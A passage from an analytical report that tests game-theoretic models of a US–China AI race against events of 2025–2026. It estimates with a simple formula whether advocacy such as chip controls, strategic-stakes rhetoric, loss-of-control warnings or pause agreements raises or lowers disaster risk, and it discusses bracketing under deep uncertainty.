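All the models assume a trade-off between precautions and speed, which Abiri disputes. He argues that clear rules reduce the uncertainty that delays investment, and that companies report that well-designed rules streamline their work. He draws support from environmental law, where a research review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) found that regulation generally has only small effects on competitiveness. US Vice President JD Vance took the opposite view in Paris in 2025, warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

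The environmental evidence is a poor guide to the AI precautions that matter most. An emissions standard limits what a carmaker can build, but the carmaker can keep working while it complies. A laboratory that holds back a finished system for three months of testing loses that time. Other precautions, such as reporting incidents or keeping records, may slow a laboratory very little.

Suppose, then, that the first half of full safety doesn't slow a team down. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader sets its safety at 0.4 and the risk is 60 percent. Under the new assumption, the runner-up gains nothing by giving up the first half, so the leader can keep it, use its lead of 0.2 for further precautions, and still win. Its safety is then 0.7 and the risk is 30 percent. Enmity also matters less, since raising it from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 60 to 80 percent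 in the original model but leaves it at 30 percent in this one. The race effect therefore shrinks considerably even if Abiri's argument is only partly right.

Most of the models also leave out the spread of safety knowledge between rivals. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that solves part of the control problem has reason to share the solution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A laggard that receives such knowledge becomes safer without slowing down, but Stafford and colleagues found that it may also become bolder.

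### Enmity that moves with trade

The United States and China went from a trade war to a truce in 2025. Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Their governments also planned a Board of Trade to agree on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods in each direction.

Warmer relations don't necessarily mean lower enmity. Bessent told his audience in New York to have "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as an escalating cycle, in which each harsher measure by Washington leads a cornered Beijing to seek leverage elsewhere, perhaps over Taiwan.

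Statements about what a victor would do are more direct evidence of enmity. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei described a strategy in which allied democracies build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then accept liberal democracy in return for a share of the benefits, or face a superior army equipped with AI. To Chinese officials, this describes a safe American victory that ends their political system. That prospect lowers V_rival on the scale used earlier, perhaps close to the value of a disaster. Two years later, Amodei called for pacing and sought global cooperation from the same officials.

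No one knows how long such effects last. In the models, a player's enmity is fixed before the race begins. If real enmity rises and falls with tariffs and summits, a single speech or campaign probably changes it less, and for less time, than the calculations imply.

### What race talk does

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the language of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story that China is bent on reaching superintelligence and using it to dominate was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and that it could come true if enough people acted on it.

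China is competing in AI, as its 2017 plan and Alibaba's roadmap show. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes only that it is racing to build a decisive system, and the public record mostly supports him. But the publications defending this position often share authors. He co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article, and Leonard Dung co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and the paper presenting the model by Roussel and colleagues. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, funded some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy.

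The effects of race talk are easiest to find in domestic politics. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation after supporters argued that the United States would otherwise lose to China. In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal, according to Transformer's count. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage.

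It is harder to show that the argument changed any outcome. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the reason he gave was that it covered only the largest models. Congress never enacted the ban on state rules. Most Americans also seem unpersuaded. Roussel and colleagues report that in an October 2025 poll, 64 percent said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, ran the poll. The headline question doesn't test what people would say after hearing that China would carry on regardless. A pollster could find out by adding a sentence about China to the question for a random half of the sample.

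Talk of a race also makes contact between the two countries politically riskier. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, accused lawmakers like him of "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

There is very little evidence of an effect inside China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. One Chinese participant said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single, second-hand remark, but it describes how the race effect could work, with foreign rhetoric weakening the people who argue for caution at home. But the Five-Year Plan, which appeared eight months after the Action Plan, still gave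 AGI only a cautious mention, so American rhetoric hadn't visibly changed the position of China's planners by then.

The models leave out the domestic route, because a message in them changes only what players expect from winning, losing or disaster. If a message also helps to defeat a safety rule in the United States, American companies can race harder even if Beijing has not reacted. The table includes this as a final assumption.

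| Assumption | Record of 2025 and 2026 | What the mismatch does to the models' race effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides seek one finish line | American officials disagree about AGI; Chinese plans stress the spread of AI; companies in both countries want AGI | Understates the harm of a message that draws a new rival into the race; overstates the harm of angering one that is not racing |
| Each state is a single player | Laboratory heads asked for a slower pace and the president refused; two administrations drew opposite chip policies from the same race | Overstates the effect of China's entry if American companies already race each other |
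| Players know who is ahead | Outsiders can compare released models but not internal ones; interested parties make claims that nobody can check | Understates the effect of exaggeration |
| Players believe in a shared disaster | Xi and Bessent speak of shared risks; American policy shows little fear | Understates the benefit of a warning that leaders believe |
| Safety costs speed | True of delays and pauses; doubtful for reporting and record-keeping | Overstates it if cheap precautions do much of the work |
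| Enmity is fixed unless a policy changes it | Relations went from a trade war to three summits in about a year | Probably overstates how long the effect of one message lasts |
| Messages act only on the expected payoffs | Companies use the race as an argument against safety rules | Understates the harm of strategic-stakes rhetoric |

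## Putting a value on advocacy when the race effect is uncertain

An advocate has to decide whether a campaign is worth running even though nobody knows how large its race effect will be. A short formula shows which unknowns matter:

expected change in disaster risk = p × (D + R)

Risk here is the probability of disaster, from 0 to 1. A negative result means risk falls, so the campaign has positive value.

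The variable p is the chance that the campaign is decisive, meaning that the policy passes with the campaign and would have failed without it. If a bill has a 40 percent chance of passing without a campaign and a 41 percent chance with one, p is 0.01. D is the policy's direct effect, the change in risk if every developer kept racing as hard as before. A law that forced laboratories to guard dangerous models against theft would have a direct effect. R, the race effect, is the rest of the change in risk, which comes from developers racing more or less hard because of the policy.

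### A campaign for chip controls

Suppose a campaign for tighter chip controls has a 1 percent chance of being decisive, and the controls would raise the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the risk is 1 minus the lead divided by enmity. With enmity at 0.6, the risk is 0.5 before the controls. D is zero because the leader wins with either lead and only its safety level affects the risk, so the controls work entirely through R.

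| What happens to enmity | Risk with controls | Change in risk | Change × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.6 | 0.333 | −0.167 | −0.00167 |
| Rises to 0.9 | 0.556 | +0.056 | +0.00056 |

If q is the chance that enmity rises to 0.9, the two outcomes cancel when 0.167 × (1 − q) equals 0.056 × q, at q = 0.75. The campaign therefore has positive expected value only if q is below 0.75. The 1 percent multiplies both outcomes, so a more influential campaign has the same break-even point but a larger benefit or harm. At q = 0.5, the campaign lowers the risk by 0.00056 on average, or about one chance in 1,800.

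The 75 percent break-even point assumes that the better performer always wins. With luck added as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, and decisiveness at 5, the risk starts at 0.246. The controls either lower it to 0.183 or raise it to 0.460, and the break-even point drops to about 23 percent. Giving the two versions equal weight puts it at 46 percent. For estimates of q between 23 and 75 percent, whether advocacy for the controls lowers expected risk depends on an assumption about luck that nobody has tested for AI.

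The formula also needs another term. Officials in both countries hear a campaign's arguments whether or not it wins, so the race effect of the message, M, belongs outside the brackets:

expected change in disaster risk = p × (D + R) + M

In the first version of the example, the campaign can expect to lower the risk by at most 0.00167. If its speeches raised enmity from 0.600 to 0.602 while the lead stayed at 0.3, the risk would rise by the same amount. One campaign among hundreds may well affect enmity less than that, but the advocate can't check, because no survey of officials could detect such a small change.

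Campaigns also seldom win exactly what they ask for. Jensen and colleagues warn against using intuitions about extreme measures to judge moderate ones, since the two can have opposite effects. Suppose the full version of a policy lowers the risk by 0.10 and a weak version raises it by 0.03. If a successful campaign gets the weak version four times out of five and the full version otherwise, success raises the risk by 0.004 on average.

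D and R are also not always separate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that tests for dangerous capabilities do little for a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a test goes badly. They add that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. A law requiring evaluations therefore has a smaller direct effect in a harder race. If campaigners win the law by emphasizing the race, and this makes the race harder, they reduce the law's direct effect.

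### Which predictions survive a change of model

A prediction about R or M deserves more trust if its sign stays the same when the model changes. The table ranks the main predictions by how well they meet this criterion, though the order of the last three is approximate.

| Rank | Prediction | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher enmity does not lower the risk | Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues | When rivals can bargain, a worse defeat can make a deal easier (Stafford and Trager) |
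| 2 | More racers raise the risk | Gan; Armstrong and colleagues in most cases | Private capabilities that vary widely (Armstrong and colleagues) |
| 3 | More fear of a shared disaster lowers the risk | Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Roussel and their colleagues | The rival will deploy anyway (Tan); fear makes a threat to resume racing less credible (Gan) |
| 4 | A wider lead lowers the risk | Armstrong and colleagues, if enmity stays the same | A capable, hostile laggard gambles (Stafford and colleagues) |
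| 5 | Openness about capabilities lowers the risk | Low enmity; rivals who can answer restraint with restraint | Hostile rivals who are close and choose only once |
| 6 | Dearer computing lowers the risk | Safety gets much harder as performance rises (Jensen and colleagues) | Safety gets only a little harder, in the same model |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the nearest equivalent of enmity makes pacing easier. So the prediction about enmity holds in every model here in which rivals compete for one prize and can't make deals, but it is less certain for other models.

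Enmity ranks first because a player that minds losing more has more to gain by cutting corners, while the added danger to its own victory stays the same. The quantities in the last three rows have opposing effects. A wider lead lets the leader relax but gives the laggard more reason to take risks. Openness reassures rivals who are far apart but alarms those who are close. More expensive computing reduces spending on both safety and performance.

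The models' agreement about enmity is still weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Robert Trager co-wrote both the model with luck and the model in which states choose when to deploy, and both use the payoffs from the 2013 report. If those payoffs misrepresent defeat, all of these models are wrong. The models also agree only on the sign of the effect, not its size.

### Four kinds of advocacy

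In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at AI Impacts, listed ways to slow the technology. By her account, people worried about extinction mostly dismissed the idea at the time. Her list includes restricting the supply of computing power, publicising the danger and organising laboratories to agree on precautions. It doesn't include rhetoric about AI's strategic stakes, since people mostly use that to argue for speed.

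The table compares the changes in risk from the report's earlier examples. The figures assume that the policy passes, or that both sides fully believe the message, so one campaign would account for only a small fraction of each change.

| Kind of advocacy | Direction of the race effect | Change in risk in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Either | −0.17 to +0.06 without luck; −0.06 to +0.21 with it |
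| Strategic-stakes rhetoric | Harmful in races for one prize | Roughly +0.05 to +0.2 |
| Warnings about loss of control | Usually helpful | Roughly −0.1 to −0.2 |
| Verification and agreements | Helpful if each side would hold back once assured about the other | −0.15 for a joint pause that holds |

Grace's suggestion would reduce the computing power available for AI in general, while export controls on chips reduce it for one side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list two priorities for a state that has decided to race: to avoid slowing itself and to slow its competitors. Beijing can therefore reasonably take the controls as a sign that Washington is racing, even if campaigners want the lead in order to go slower. Campaigners could reduce that risk by asking for a cap on both countries, or by tying the controls to a public commitment about how American developers would use the extra time.

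**Strategic-stakes rhetoric.** An advocate might accept some harm from stressing AI's strategic stakes because it gets officials to listen. Suppose this raises the chance of passing a licensing law from 1 percent to 2 percent, and the law would cut the risk by 0.02. The gain is 0.0002. In the public-information example, convincing both governments that AI is twice as valuable to the winner raises the risk by about 0.11. If the campaign caused even one five-hundredth of that increase, it would cancel its own gain. A defender could reply that one more voice adds less than that because officials hear this argument every day, but a voice that adds so little probably doesn't double the chance of passing a law either.

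**Warnings about loss of control** can help even if the campaign never wins a policy, because M lowers the risk without being multiplied by p. A small game in Grace's essay shows when they work. Each of two players can build a dangerous system at a cost of 1. A player that builds alone takes 10 units from the other, but if anyone builds, there is some chance that both players lose 10 instead. When that chance is 50 percent, each player gets 0 if neither builds and expects −6 if both do. If only one builds, the builder expects −1 and the other expects −10. Each player therefore does best by copying the other.

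In the game, players always build when the chance of disaster is below 45 percent and never build when it is above 90 percent. Grace points out that the numbers are invented and that extinction would cost far more than ten times as much as the research. If a disaster costs 100 instead of 10, the lower cutoff falls to about 8 percent. According to Grace, the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 percent, a range that includes this cutoff.

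The upper cutoff stays at 90 percent however bad the disaster is, because a player who holds back while the other builds still faces the same danger. A frightening warning can therefore restrain a government that expects its rival to hold back too, but it has almost no effect on one that is sure its rival will build. Tan's model gives the same result.

Verification and agreements affect that expectation. Inspections may be enough in a trust game, but a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate how likely an agreement is, and they concede that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing one.

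A campaign for a joint pause could be as valuable as the chip campaign even if its odds of success are low. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a joint pause removes a risk of 0.15, so a campaign for one would need only about a 0.4 percent chance of being decisive to match the 0.00056 reduction in risk that the chip campaign achieves at q = 0.5. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models, and in Gan's main example a verified pause lasts less than two years.

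Grace also questions the assumption that advocates can influence only the US government. If American officials would slow down if not for China, she argues, then Chinese officials are in a good position to propose slowing down together, and advocates can talk to them or to someone who knows them. When she wrote to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, perhaps a hundred replied, and she found it much like dealing with Americans. But these researchers don't set government policy.

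Deterrence is a riskier alternative to an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a system in which states prevent each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make large, easily attacked data centres unnecessary. Deterrence also requires every government to know about the threat and believe it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or racing is more likely to lead to nuclear escalation.

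### Whether race effects should count at all

People who disagree about slowing AI often agree that race effects can decide whether a campaign does good. Grace summarises the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that pressure to slow down would mostly affect the United States and its most careful companies, so reckless competitors would finish first. She also quotes Steven Byrnes, who expected a push for regulation to fail and to turn AI researchers against people who worry about safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reason from race effects but reach the opposite conclusion, because they think a country that races gives its rival a reason to race. They are more confident that racing changes the rival's beliefs about its incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves.

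Grace replies to Alexander that even in a race, it isn't obvious whether going faster is the better choice. She built a spreadsheet model in which a player's safety work also makes its rival's system safer, but by half as much as its own. In one example, the rival spends nothing on safety, a player who takes every precaution is certain to lose, and an AI that nobody has made safe has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom. The player should still put everything into safety, because making the rival's system half as dangerous is worth more than an even chance of winning.

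Let d be the chance that an unsafe system causes a disaster and e the player's enmity, with payoffs as in the first model. If both players race, each expects (1 − d)(1 − e/2). If one puts everything into safety while the other races, the safe player expects (1 − d/2)(1 − e). Choosing safety is therefore better whenever d is greater than e. In Grace's example, d is greater because the rival's victory is only about 5 percent worse than the player's own. With enmity at 0.6, as in the chip example, the danger would have to exceed 60 percent. Grace's conclusion therefore holds between rivals who would find each other's victory tolerable, and people who use strategic-stakes rhetoric are trying to persuade governments that a rival's victory would be intolerable.

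Grace says her own models probably aren't very good, and claims only that the best speed is sensitive to many quantities within plausible ranges. Someone could go further and leave race models out of the estimate entirely. Her list of valuable technologies that many countries have held back gives some support for this. Human cloning, for example, is barely pursued anywhere, although no treaty binds every country to avoid it, so a model that predicted an inevitable race would have been wrong. But cloning doesn't offer a country power over other states, which is what people fear about AI.

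Ignoring the models makes sense where their predictions change sign. If an advocate has no idea whether a longer lead makes a race safer, R is as likely to be positive as negative, and the advocate should decide based on D. Ignoring the models makes less sense for enmity, because they mostly agree on the direction of its effect, though the size is uncertain. Setting that effect to zero would also be a guess, and would favour strategic-stakes rhetoric.

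### Bracketing

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a principled way to leave out effects that nobody can judge. In its framework, a person with poor evidence has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. One option is better than another only if it does at least as well at every probability in the range and better at some. Suppose the advocate can say only that q, the chance of strong resentment, lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. The chip campaign lowers the risk by 0.00056 at 0.5 and raises it by 0.00033 at 0.9, so it is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, and the advocate is clueless about it.

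In the paper's main example, a donor chooses between malaria nets and a charity that grants wishes to sick children. The nets are worth 10 to one child, and the wish is worth 1 to another. But saving lives may affect population growth, and therefore the resources left for future generations. With those effects included, the nets are worth anything from −60 to 15 in total and the wish is worth 6. Bracketing lets the donor set aside the effects on future generations and choose the nets.

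An advocate cannot set the race effect aside in the same way and count only D, because Kollin and colleagues set aside people (or other places where value can occur), not causes. A campaign's direct effect and its race effect fall on the same people, everyone a disaster would kill, so setting those people aside would remove the direct effect too.

Bracketing may favour a different cause. Suppose the campaign's budget could instead buy nets that would save one child. The nets are clearly better for that child, and for everyone else the comparison is unclear. Kollin and colleagues prefer a version of bracketing that looks for the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, one option is clearly better. Such a group can contain the child and up to about 1,800 others. In a larger group, the campaign's best case, a fall of 0.00056 in each person's chance of dying, could outweigh the child's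 life. The nets are better for every such group, so the donor should buy them. This fits the paper's conclusion that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits.

Kollin and colleagues suggest that bracketing could also apply to reasons or events, but they don't develop the idea. If it applied to causes, the answer would depend on how the advocate divided them. If the race effect of chip controls is a single item, its sign is unclear and the advocate can drop it. If the longer lead and the resentment are separate items, each has a clear sign, so the advocate can't drop either. The longer lead lowers the risk by 0.167 and the resentment raises it by between 0.111 and 0.200. Because these effects point in opposite directions, bracketing gives no answer.

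The simpler version of bracketing, which drops each unclear item separately, can also recommend an option that is certain to be worse. In one of the paper's cases, option A is always worth 11 in total and option B is always worth 20. But B's 20 goes to one of two people, and nobody can say which. Dropping both of them leaves a third person, to whom A gives 1 and B gives nothing, so the method picks A. An agreement certain to prevent an accident in one of two countries could be rejected in the same way if nobody knew which country it would be.

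The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that the uncertainty is so deep. In a passage that Kollin and colleagues quote, they argue that no reasonable range of probabilities includes one on which reducing AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this overconfident because efforts to prevent a catastrophe can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, for example, and drawing attention to catastrophic risks could show malicious people new ways to do harm. A campaign could also backfire by speeding up a race. But these examples don't show that backfiring is as likely as success, and the models give reasons to think it is less likely for some kinds of advocacy.

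### What a model must supply before its prediction deserves weight

A model's results follow from its assumptions, so the evidence that matters is evidence for those assumptions. A useful first step is to find where a prediction changes sign and measure which side of that point the real world is on. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the predicted effect of more expensive computing changes sign at θ = α/β, where θ measures how much harder safety gets as performance rises. They cite a finding that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve at similar rates as they grow. This suggests that α/β is close to 1, although the finding concerns the size of the models, not computing power. If it is, the sign depends on whether θ is above 1, which nobody has measured.

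Jensen and colleagues published the code that solves their game, so other researchers could rerun it with measured values once they are available. In the models with luck, the break-even point for chip controls falls from 75 to 23 percent as decisiveness falls from unbounded to 5. Evidence on how often the better-resourced developer reaches a new capability first would narrow that range.

A model should also predict something before it happens. The evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* is the only one here that researchers have tested directly on human players, and its standard form predicted their behavior badly when the risk of a setback was highest. Until someone explains that gap, its predictions shouldn't change anyone's estimate of what a government will do. Comparing Chinese developers in 2027 could fairly test Stafford and colleagues' model, if researchers wrote down its predictions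 first.

Such evidence is worth most to an advocate who is close to the break-even point. At q = 0.75, the chip campaign has no value on average. If the advocate could find out beforehand whether the controls would cause strong resentment, and campaigned only if they wouldn't, the expected fall in risk would be 0.25 × 0.167 × 0.01, or about 0.0004. At q = 0.5, the same knowledge would raise the campaign's expected value by 50 percent. At q = 0.1, it would add only about 4 percent, so the advocate might as well start campaigning without it.
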